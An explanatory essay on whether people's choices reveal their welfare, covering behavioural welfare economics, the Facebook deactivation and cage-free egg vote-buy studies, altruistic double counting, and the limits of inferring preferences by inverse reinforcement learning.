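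Bernheim and Rangel let economists rank more options by excluding suspect choices, if they can justify the exclusions. In later work, Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person had the right information but misunderstood the options, and would have chosen differently had they understood them. That may apply to a worker who thinks her employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund, but not to Leo, who understood what he was choosing between when he considered the mug and the $5. For Nina, one economist might exclude Friday's decision because she gave too much weight to the effort of the form, while another might exclude Monday's because she wasn't yet feeling that effort. As Bernheim and Rangel say about a similar case, the pattern of choices can't show which economist is right.

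### Is there a rational person inside?

Many behavioural economists try to work out what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with complete and consistent preferences, who is trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They call the approach "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman, who endorses the approach.

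Infante and colleagues' main example is a cafeteria where Joe takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, want the cafeteria's director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgment. They define this as what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all these powers but otherwise has the same tastes and feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this information may not settle how he should weigh health against enjoyment. If so, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is displayed more prominently, as Joe does, and Joe has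 no hidden preference for the director to discover.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same gas or electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more than she needs to has made a mistake, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking about her tastes.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that economists can ask whether a preference is well informed and consistent without assuming anything about an inner agent. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't need an inner agent either, and Bernheim agrees that people often weigh the different aspects of their options only when they have to choose. Fumagalli adds that people's choices are rarely so inconsistent that economists can learn nothing from them. Even when someone's price for a good depends on the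 question, economists can often find upper and lower limits for that price, as with Leo's mug.

This answers the charge that everyone who corrects people's choices must believe in an inner agent. It doesn't help the cafeteria director, because a method that avoids that assumption also leaves Joe's choice between cake and fruit unresolved. The objection seems right in cases like Joe's, where the person understands the options and is simply undecided. It has much less force against telling an investor that two funds hold the same shares and that one charges ten times as much.

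Sometimes a person has to rank options on someone else's behalf. A doctor with an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Infante and colleagues would let the doctor adjust the answers to fit a consistent model, which they call "regularisation", as long as nobody claims to have discovered what the patient really preferred.

### Preference as evidence of welfare

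Even if an economist could find a complete and consistent ranking of a person's preferences, it might not show what is good for that person. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that preferences are evidence of welfare but don't constitute it. They think economists can use this evidence without first choosing a theory of what makes a life go well.

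Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions under which, according to Hausman, a choice is evidence of what is good for the chooser:

- She has true beliefs about what her options are.
- She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
- Her choice aims at her own good.

Economists can often test the first condition by asking people factual questions. Workers who think their employer's shares are safer than a diversified fund don't meet this condition, and neither did Romeo when he thought Juliet was dead.

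Competence is harder to test, because we can't tell whether someone judges her own good well unless we already know something about what is good for her. Hausman relies here on what he calls platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. These are enough for easy cases, but not for harder ones, such as one in a study of colonoscopies that Hersch describes. Patients' preferences had almost no correlation with how long the procedure took (0.03), but a much stronger one with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes (0.67). A patient may therefore prefer a longer procedure with more total pain if it ends gently. We can't tell from the platitude that pain is bad whether she is a poor judge of her own good or reasonably cares about how she will remember the procedure.

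The third condition fails when a slightly hungry person gives her sandwich to a starving stranger, or when Carla gives to the hospital out of duty. It can also fail less obviously, as when the worker stays out of the retirement plan to support her parents. Her employer's records look the same whether she is helping them or has never opened the form.

Hersch accepts much of this but objects that the account gives economists no reason to rely on choices in particular. The platitudes that support trusting people's choices can equally support trusting what they say about their satisfaction with life. If people choose higher incomes but report little extra happiness when they get them, a government needs to know which measure to trust. Choices may be easier to measure, and using them may show more respect for people's autonomy, but neither advantage makes choices a more accurate measure of welfare.

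This is a good objection to relying on choices by default, but it is less serious for an economist who checks how well the conditions hold in each case. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a ten-year-old picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She knows what she is getting, and her choice is better evidence than any survey. Passive choice is common in retirement saving, so what workers say should count for more there. The difficulty remains when two measures disagree and seem about equally trustworthy.

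Fumagalli defends the rival view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her informed preferences. On his account, she must have accurate information and have considered her options with some care, but she doesn't have to know everything or be perfectly consistent. He also thinks defenders of this view don't have to list everything that makes a life go well. Getting what she wants might benefit a person through better health in one case and enjoyment in another. He grants that philosophers disagree about some cases, including preferences that seem unrelated to a person's own life, but denies that this is enough to reject the theory.

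Abigail wants the Republicans to win the Senate although it won't benefit her. Her preference is still a problem for him, however well informed she is. Hausman and McPherson don't count it as evidence about her own welfare, because she doesn't hold it for her own benefit. The two views differ less in everyday policy, since both favour giving more weight to well-informed choices.

### Choice and expected happiness

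If people's choices are doubtful evidence of welfare, one alternative is to ask how happy they are. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) studied how closely choices and happiness agree. They described pairs of options to 2,699 people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied. Some people answered only one of these questions. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and an otherwise similar job paying $140,000 that allowed 6 hours.

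| Who answered | Same option for both questions | Sleep for happiness, but chose money | Money for happiness, but chose sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a Denver waiting room | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| National sample of American adults | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Students at Cornell University | 75% | 23% | 1% |

The students' figures leave out the 8% who expected no difference in happiness. Across all the scenarios, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. The disagreements were systematic. In all seven scenarios that offered more money at the expense of something such as sleep, time or a shorter commute, people favoured money more in their choices than in their predictions. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers.

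The 83% figure may be too high, because people who answer two similar questions close together may try to sound consistent. The choices were also all hypothetical. But the conflicting answers can't be due to bad forecasts of happiness, because these people chose the option they expected to make them less happy.

Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped explain choices that expected happiness didn't. So someone who takes the $140,000 job may accept being more tired in order to provide for her children. *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, in UCLA Anderson Review, raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes. But other researchers have proposed that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as dollars, and too little to how they will feel. That would produce some of the same answers,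 but it would mean the choices were mistakes.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared people's choices about Facebook with the happiness they reported. The researchers paid users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. They first asked 2,743 users, according to an early summary of the paper, how much money they would want for this. According to City AM's *Every day, we vote with our clicks that we value Facebook*, they then split those who would accept $102 or less into a group that was paid to leave for the month and a group that wasn't.

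People who left Facebook for an experiment spent more time watching television alone and more time with friends and family. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. They also used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. The payment they wanted for deactivating again fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?*

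These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people's choices always show what makes them happiest. Participants felt better without Facebook, yet they still wanted a good deal of money to stay away. They may have valued hearing news or keeping in touch with people enough to accept feeling slightly worse. They also knew they had left Facebook, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The experiment doesn't show how leaving would have affected users who wanted more than $102, who may have depended on Facebook more.

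The 14% fall may mean that users had overestimated how much they would miss Facebook. Adding up their original figures would then overstate Facebook's benefit to them, as Allcott and colleagues warn. In an earlier version of *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, they thought any such error was probably small compared with the benefit, and most of the benefit does remain after a 14% reduction. But a month away may also have broken a habit, in which case the first figure was right when users gave it and their preferences changed afterwards.

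Reported happiness can't simply decide the matter, because it has problems of its own. Infante and colleagues note that people's judgments of their lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Bernheim finds serious conceptual difficulties in measuring welfare by reported well-being, and prefers to define it by choice. Yet choices don't decide it either. Before the experiment, the user who wanted $100 would have turned down $90 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and afterwards she would have taken it. If both choices count, Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank the month on Facebook against the $90. An economist who gives more weight to experience would go by the second choice, since she made it after finding out what a month without Facebook was like. (The issue also matters to companies that rank posts by how much people engage with them.)

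## How personal, moral and political judgments mix in one answer

The Facebook users who named a price for a month away were each deciding about their own account while their friends stayed. Someone who wanted $100 to leave by herself might have left for nothing if her friends were leaving too. She might also think that Facebook harms teenagers, or that the government shouldn't regulate it. Any of these views can affect the figure she gives when a researcher asks what Facebook is worth to her.

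### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff argued in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) that people act as consumers in some settings and as citizens in others. As consumers they ask what they want for themselves, and as citizens they ask what the community ought to do and give reasons that other people can accept or reject.

Sagoff tried this out on his students. Disney had planned a ski resort in Mineral King, a remote valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Few students expected to visit the valley while it was wild, and many more said they would go if Disney built the resort. But when Sagoff asked whether the government had been right to approve the plan, nearly all said no. An economist who looked only at where they would spend their money would have found a good case for building the resort.

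Sagoff thinks it is a category mistake to put a price on the students' objection. The students were claiming that the resort would be wrong, and how much they would pay to stop it has no bearing on whether they were right. He seems right about the claim itself. But protecting the valley means giving up ski holidays and jobs, so a citizen still has to decide how much she would give up to protect it, and she can express that in dollars.

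Nyborg (1996), in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, modeled the two roles mathematically. Each person has a well-being function, v(x, y), where x is her income and y is the amount of some public good, such as clean water. She also has a social welfare function, W(v1, v2, …, vn), which combines her estimates of how well each of the n people in society is doing, weighted as she thinks fair. She uses v when looking after herself and W when judging for everyone. Nyborg's example is a politician who is supposed to consider the national interest in parliament but can buy whatever she likes at the grocery shop on the way home.

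Suppose Erik lives in a town of 100 people that is thinking of cleaning up its lake. A clean lake is worth $80 a year to each of the 50 people who swim and $4 a year to each of the others, including Erik. He knows this, and he thinks a dollar matters equally to everyone.

| What Erik takes the question to be | His answer |
|---|---|
| What is a clean lake worth to me? | $4 |
| What is the most that everyone should have to pay? | $42 |
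| What should I give up if nobody else will pay? | Up to $4,200 |

The $42 is the average value across the town, and the $4,200 is the total. In practice, Erik would stop well short of $4,200, because each further dollar would hurt him more than the last. His answers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions. In Nyborg's own example, a Norwegian who would pay a tenth of a cent a year for her own benefit could state $4,300 when judging for all 4.3 million Norwegians and assuming she alone would pay.

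Survey respondents seem to interpret the same question differently. Nyborg describes a study in which David Schkade and John Payne recorded what people said while they answered a question about paying for nets to save birds from oil ponds. About 41% mentioned that if everyone did their part, no household would have to give much. They offered $33 on average, compared with $99 for the whole sample. One person with little money offered $1,000 a year. Nyborg interprets such answers as judgments about what is best for society, made with different assumptions about who else would pay. Some of these people may have just guessed the cost of the nets and worked out their share, which isn't a valuation of any kind.

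The confusion matters when someone adds up the answers. If everyone in Erik's town answers the first question, or everyone answers the second, the total is $4,200, which is what the lake is worth to them. But if the swimmers answer the first and the others answer the second, the total is $6,100, and the town could spend $6,000 on a lake worth $4,200. A survey that asks people to vote on a tax makes clear that everyone will pay, but each respondent still has to decide whether to answer for herself or for the town.

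### Voting for one kind of egg and buying another

In 2008, Californians voted on Proposition 2, which was meant to end the use of small cages for laying hens. It passed with 63.5% of the vote, 8.2 million to 4.7 million (UC Law SF, 2008). Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that 90% to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from small cages. In a national sample of supermarkets that Bovay and Sumner (2013) cite, cage-free white eggs cost about $1 a dozen, or 56%, more than ordinary ones.

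Ten years later, 63% of voters approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, puts the share of consumers who bought cage-free eggs at 25%. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, put the cage-free share of eggs sold at about 15%. Even if the higher figure is right, voters shop like everyone else, and every cage-free buyer voted yes, about three-fifths of the yes votes came from people who bought other eggs or none.

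Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap, and it occurs with products other than eggs. Vukina and colleagues mention a 1976 referendum in Michigan in which 64% voted to require deposits on drink containers, when returnable containers made up less than 15% of consumers' beer purchases. But they also cite a Swedish study of genetically modified food that found no difference between what people would pay to avoid it themselves and what they would pay for a ban.

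Paul and colleagues compared each person's vote with their own purchase in a laboratory experiment, which ruled out the possibility that the people voting for cage-free eggs were not the people buying eggs. Lusk describes the experiment in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*. Participants could buy an expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with caged eggs, a snack with no animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group, and if the ban passed they chose again. In the basic version, about 80% of those who had picked the cheaper cookie voted to ban it. After a ban, between 22% and 43% of the people who had bought a cookie went without, depending on the version of the experiment.

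### Why people vote against what they buy

One explanation is free-riding, which means leaving other people to pay for something that benefits everyone. In the model that Vukina and colleagues use, a shopper minds every carton of caged eggs that anyone buys. Let c be the dollar value of the distress each carton causes her, d the extra price of cage-free eggs, and N the number of other people buying caged eggs. She buys cage-free eggs if c is greater than d. She votes for a ban if c × (N + 1) is greater than d, because the ban removes everyone's cartons and still costs her only d. If c is 1 cent, d is $1 and N is 10,000, a cage-free carton costs her $1 and spares her 1 cent's worth of distress, while a ban costs her $1 and spares her about $100 worth. She can therefore vote for the ban and still buy caged eggs with the same preferences.

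Vukina and colleagues compared votes and egg sales in 18,837 California precincts and found an average gap of 47 percentage points. As their model predicts, the gap was wider where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones, and narrower where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties. The price result only weakly supports free-riding, because fewer people buy cage-free eggs when they cost more, whatever their reasons for voting. The model also implies that when N is in the millions, anyone who minds cages even slightly should vote yes, so those who voted no must not have cared about hens at all. But some of them may have cared and still thought the law shouldn't decide which eggs people eat.

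Woolley tried to measure the public part of the value. From store records, he estimated that the median consumer would pay only 11 cents extra per dozen for cage-free eggs, when the average markup was $1.06. He then compared precincts where the ban would cost shoppers different amounts, using price differences caused by supermarket chains' stocking decisions rather than local demand. People facing a higher cost were less likely to vote yes. From this, he estimated that the median voter valued the ban at about $20 a year, including about $17 for better treatment of hens across the whole market.

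The $17 is the value people showed at the ballot box minus the value they showed in the shop. It includes anything else that makes people more generous when voting, such as the satisfaction of siding with the hens. Economists call a vote cast for that kind of satisfaction expressive. Suppose a ban would leave a voter $20 a year worse off overall, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result. Voting yes then has an expected cost to her of two ten-thousandths of a cent a year, so even a very slight pleasure in supporting the ban would outweigh it.

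Free-riding and expressive voting should both make the gap larger in larger groups, because a ban there spares more hens and a single vote is less likely to decide the result. Paul and colleagues tested this by having people vote in groups of about five or about fifty. But the gap was larger in the small groups. Free-riding could still produce a gap among five people, but only if most of those who bought the cheaper cookie would pay more than a fifth of the price difference, but less than all of it, to prevent each purchase. It would be odd for so many people to fall within that range.

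*Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) reports a related online experiment with money, in groups of 4 and 200. People were less willing to give voluntarily in the large groups, but just as willing to vote for redistribution. That voting didn't change with group size is more evidence against expressive voting. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, when each giver had one matched partner to help, people were about as willing to give as to vote for redistribution, in both group sizes. So the same concern for poorer participants may motivate both giving and voting, and people may give less when their own gift would make little difference in a large group. Buying one carton of cage-free eggs is more like giving to a large group.

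Lack of information probably explains part of the egg gap. Shoppers may think they are already buying cage-free eggs, or may not think about cages until they see a campaign about them. Paul and colleagues found some support for this when they told people clearly what kind of eggs were in each cookie. But even then, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share of purchased snacks made with cage-free eggs.

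The remaining explanation is that people rank things differently as shoppers and as voters, as Sagoff thought. Lusk calls this "inconsistent preferences" and admits that it isn't very satisfying, since he arrives at it by elimination. An earlier thesis on the same experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations it tested. Free-riding probably accounts for much of the statewide gap, because one shopper can do so little for California's hens. But it doesn't explain why the gap was larger among five people than among fifty. The difference between the roles of shopper and voter seems a more likely explanation there.

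Surveys on other causes show a similar pattern. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) asked more than 3,500 people about supporting various causes through government action, their own donations, or both. Between 10% and 25% approved of public action but wouldn't donate, according to AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*. When they had to choose public action, private action or a combination, most people chose a combination. The questions were hypothetical. Also, someone who wants everyone to pay a fair share could give the same answers as someone who hopes others will pay.

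Since Proposition 12 took full effect in 2022, purchases in California no longer show who would choose cage-free eggs, because shops can't legally sell eggs from caged hens. Researchers therefore asked 3,000 egg consumers in California, Massachusetts and Nevada how much they would have to save on eggs before they would vote to repeal their state's ban. Nearly a third said no saving would be enough, according to Faunalytics' *Are Consumers Willing To Give Up Animal Welfare Regulations?*. Californians who did name a figure wanted to save an average of $1.34 on eggs that cost them $4.58. That is more than the markup most shoppers had refused to pay before the ban, but people often want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the vote in this survey was hypothetical.

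### Cars that people admire but would not buy

Voters supported an egg law that went beyond their own purchases, but with driverless cars, people have approved of a rule in principle and rejected it both as buyers and as law. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. They described a car that must either kill its passenger or drive into a group of pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

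Other participants said how likely they were to buy a car programmed this way. They still rated it as the more moral car, but they were less keen to buy it, especially when they imagined a family member riding with them. They also did not want the law to require it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

These people may have had moral as well as selfish reasons for their choices. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that would minimise deaths. The reluctance was greater when family was in the car, and many people think that parents have a duty to protect their own children first. A mother who refuses to buy the self-sacrificing car may be following one moral judgment over another. She may also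 oppose the law for a reason unrelated to her own car. If such a law put many people off driverless cars, and those cars were safer than human drivers, more people could die overall. Bonnefon and colleagues raise this worry.

The surveys were about rare, invented accidents, and none of the participants could buy such a car. But they show that asking people what is most moral doesn't tell us what law they want. A person's moral judgment about the best outcome can differ from their political judgment about what to require of everyone.

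### Wanting everyone to leave

A difference between what people choose for themselves and what they want for everyone doesn't have to involve morality at all. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They asked three things, with payments designed to make honest answers pay:

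1. How much would you need to deactivate your account for four weeks while everyone else keeps theirs?
2. How much would you need if other participating students at your university had been asked to deactivate theirs for money?
3. Would you pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate, including you?

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
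| Leaving when others have been asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The TikTok figures make sense if we treat the average user as one person. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to her, being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one off it is worth −$79, then she would need to be paid $55 to leave by herself but would pay $24 for everyone to leave. She uses the app because being left out is worse. When the researchers asked students why they used a platform they would rather live without, the most common answer was fear of missing out. The $55 is the difference between using TikTok and being the only one off it, so we can't infer from it that TikTok makes her better off than she would be on a campus without it.

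The averages don't show how much users disagreed. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for everyone to leave. The average payment rose to $43 when *Product market traps in social media* (2026) included students who didn't use TikTok. The sample also leaned towards people open to deactivating, since only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, agreed to take part in the deactivation study.

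Students knew the mass deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at their university. On average, Instagram users gave it about a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, which suggests that doubt about the deactivation doesn't explain the result. The researchers also repeated the study with map and navigation apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. Students wanted to keep the maps, even when everyone else would lose them too. Some students may still have been thinking of their classmates' mental health as well as their own. But self-interest alone can explain why someone would pay for a rule she wouldn't follow by herself.

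### Counting the same benefit twice

When one person's answer includes concern for another, adding their answers together can make a bad project look good. Suppose a park costs $80 and is worth $60 to Ann. Bob would never use it but would pay $30 for it because Ann would gain. Their stated values add up to $90, more than the cost, so the park seems worth building.

Bob's $30 comes to 50 cents for every dollar Ann gains. If we count his concern for Ann when she gets a park, we should also count it when she gets money.

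| | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An $80 park | $60 | $30 | $90 |
| $80 in cash for Ann | $80 | $40 | $120 |

Ann would rather have the cash, and Bob would rather she had it too. They also can't split the cost of the park in a way that suits both. Ann won't pay more than $60. If she pays exactly $60, she is no better off, so Bob pays $20 and gets nothing for it. If she pays $50, she is $10 better off, which is worth $5 to Bob, but he now has to pay $30. The less she pays, the more Bob loses. Leaving out Bob's $30 and comparing the cost with Ann's $60 shows that the park isn't worth $80.

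The economist Paul Milgrom made this argument in 1993, in the book of papers from Exxon's conference on contingent valuation. He concluded that economists shouldn't add sympathy for other users to the value those users already place on a good.

The usual reply is that some altruists want others to have a particular good. Bob may want Ann to spend time outdoors without caring whether she has more money. In that case, the $30 he places on the park depends on the park being there, and giving Ann cash would not replace it. If Ann pays $55 and Bob pays $25, each ends up $5 better off. A researcher could find out which kind of concern Bob has by asking whether he would be just as pleased if Ann got the money instead.

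Milgrom's argument is also weaker when the total doesn't include the beneficiary's own valuation. Hens can't answer a survey or spend $80, so including a voter's concern for them doesn't count the same value twice. The same is true for someone who wants a wild coast to stay clean for its own sake. But someone who would pay to protect the coast only because fishermen depend on it is in Bob's position, since the total already includes the fishermen's own losses.

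Nyborg's distinction adds another difficulty, because Bob's $30 may be his judgment, as a citizen, of what the park is worth to the town rather than a measure of his own benefit. Adding it to Ann's $60 would then mix an opinion about the benefits with the benefits themselves. The economist Myrick Freeman objected that nobody asks whether people buy cars for speed or for prestige, so motives shouldn't matter for environmental values either. His objection is fair for forecasting car sales but less convincing for adding up how much people gain, because the total is only right if each figure measures a gain to the person who gave it.

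### Which preferences should count

Now suppose the park would cost $40, and Bob dislikes Ann enough to pay $30 to stop her from having it. If we subtract his $30 from her $60, the park no longer looks worth building. Most people would say Bob's spite shouldn't count against Ann, but an economist who counts every preference needs a reason to ignore it.

Harsanyi, a utilitarian, argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that we should judge policies by how well they satisfy everyone's preferences taken together, leaving out antisocial preferences such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He reasoned that we take other people's preferences into account out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

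A stricter utilitarian could object that a spiteful person's satisfaction still counts, and that the harm to his victim will usually outweigh it. But if 100 neighbours would each pay $1 to annoy Ann, their $100 outweighs her $60. A harder objection to answer is that antisocial motives are difficult to identify. Someone who wants a rich tax evader to lose his yacht may be envious, or may want the law to treat people equally, and would pay the same amount either way.

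The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to leave out much more. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he separated personal preferences, which are about what a person gets herself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. His example is a town that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and another 20 would use neither but want the pool because they admire athletes. If we count only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 50 to 40. If we count the admirers too, the pool wins by 60 to 50, and the theatregoers lose because other people think more highly of swimmers. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. He worried mainly about prejudice. If enough people think that members of some race deserve less, a policy that counts those preferences will give them less, even though it seems to treat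 everyone's preferences equally.

H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied in 1979 that nobody is counted twice in the pool example, because each admirer has one preference and it counts once. Ignoring that preference, he argued, would treat the admirers as less than equal. This is a good reply if the town is holding a vote, since a citizen may vote for a pool she will never use. It is less persuasive if the town is trying to measure how much each resident would benefit. Decancq mentions an example that Hausman takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone wants a sick stranger to recover. If the stranger recovers, the person who wished for it hasn't necessarily gained anything.

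Dworkin's rule excludes generous preferences as well as hateful ones. A parent's wish for her son to get a good school place is external, and so is a donor's concern for children in hospital. The government can still count the son's and the patients' own interests directly. But hens don't have a vote, so if voters' concern for them doesn't count either, someone has to decide separately how much their suffering matters. The rule would exclude most of the $20 a year that Woolley estimated for Proposition 12.

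Dworkin admitted that people often can't separate their personal preferences from their external ones. A white student who wants white classmates has a preference about his own company, but he has it because of what he thinks of other people. Dworkin therefore thought legal rights should take some decisions out of the majority's hands where external preferences were likely to decide them, rather than expecting officials to subtract prejudice from a total. Switzerland did roughly this in 2003, when its highest court ruled against deciding citizenship applications by popular vote, partly because rejected applicants had a right to be given reasons. A voter who rejected a Turkish applicant might have acted from prejudice or from worry about his own job, and a secret ballot couldn't show which.

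## Why behaviour alone does not tell an AI system what people want

Most of the behaviour that an AI system can record does not reveal people's reasons for it. Developers would still like such a system to watch how people drive, shop or work, infer what they want, and help them get it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a description of a person's situation, including the states she can be in, the actions open to her, and where each action leads. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets the task of finding a reward function that makes her observed behaviour optimal, which means that no other behaviour would earn a higher total reward.

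Ng and Russell found that usually far too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. The simplest gives zero for everything, so every way of behaving earns the same total and is optimal. A commuter who drives to work maximises this reward, and so does one who drives in circles. They called this problem degeneracy. Afriat's theorem similarly leaves economists with many utility functions that fit the same choices. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but the person's real preference may be weaker, since someone who only just prefers the car to the bus may also drive every day.

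Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and sometimes it doesn't matter which one the system infers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes between using an inferred reward function to imitate someone and using it to find out what she wants. A developer who wants a car to drive like a careful human can accept any reward function that produces careful driving. But if the system has to act in new situations, or do better than the person did, it matters which reward function is correct.

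Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how an observer can narrow down what a person wants by changing the environment and watching what the person does. If the commuter's usual road closes and she takes a detour to the same office, she probably wasn't driving for the sake of the road. A reward of zero for every outcome still fits her behaviour, because someone who cares about nothing might do anything. To reject it, the observer needs an assumption about how likely people are to do what they want.

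### Noisy rationality

The usual view is that people tend towards better actions but don't always take the best one. AI researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, and write it as

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

where "∝" means "is proportional to" and the value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. If β is 0 she picks at random, and if β is very large she almost always picks the best. Under this rule, a reward of zero predicts random behaviour, so the commuter's steady driving is strong evidence against it.

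With β set to 1 and only two options, this is the logit rule. The shopper took the cheap carton, A, on 73 trips out of 100, and the cage-free carton, B, on the other 27. What her choices show about the gap in value between the cartons depends on β:

| Assumed β | Value of A minus value of B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| −1 | −1 |

All three rows predict that she takes the cheap carton about 73% of the time. In the second row, she strongly prefers the cheap carton but often picks the cage-free one by mistake. In the third, she prefers the cage-free carton but usually picks the cheap one by mistake. This could happen if the cheap carton had a picture of a meadow on it and she mistook it for the cage-free one.

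If β is positive and the same for all her choices, the observer can still tell which things matter more to her. But people are better at some decisions than others. Suppose she also picks pension fund C over fund D 60% of the time. With a β of 1 for both decisions, the gap between the funds is about 0.4, so she seems to care less about her pension than about eggs. If her β for pensions is only 0.1, because the leaflets confuse her, the gap is about 4. An AI system that used the same β for both decisions would then focus on the one that matters less to her.

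### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an AI system couldn't work out from behaviour alone how reliably people's choices reflect what they want, however much it observed. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function and a decision procedure (a "planner") that turns the reward into actions. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the behaviour, which different pairs of reward function and planner could produce, just as 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4 all multiply to 12.

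Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour. For each reward function, there is a decision procedure that ignores it and produces exactly what the person did. So an observer can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about how the person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't deduce what ought to be from what is.

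Four kinds of pair fit the behaviour perfectly and tell us nothing useful, or something worse:

| Decision procedure | Reward function |
|---|---|
| She acts as she does whatever she wants | Zero for everything |
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
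| The reverse of a sensible account of how she decides | The negative of a sensible account of what she wants |

The second pair makes her perfectly rational by definition, so a smoker who keeps trying to quit wants every cigarette and every failed attempt. The last pair is the most alarming, because an AI system that adopted it would work against her. Something similar happened in baseball in 1919, when some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose. A dropped ball could come from a player who wanted to win but fielded badly, or from one who wanted to lose and dropped it on purpose.

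If an AI system treated every reward function as possible, it would also have no safe way to act. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why simple explanations don't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do is a million bits long. Any program that contains a sensible reward function and decision procedure can produce her behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes perhaps another hundred bits. So the sensible program can't be much shorter than a million bits. Each of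 the first three pairs in the table needs only the program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The fourth pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

The sensible pair is probably longer than the others because it must also separate her mistakes from her wishes. In one experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers. Nearly everyone would call that a bias, but the record of their offers doesn't give its size for each person and each good, or explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account must do both.

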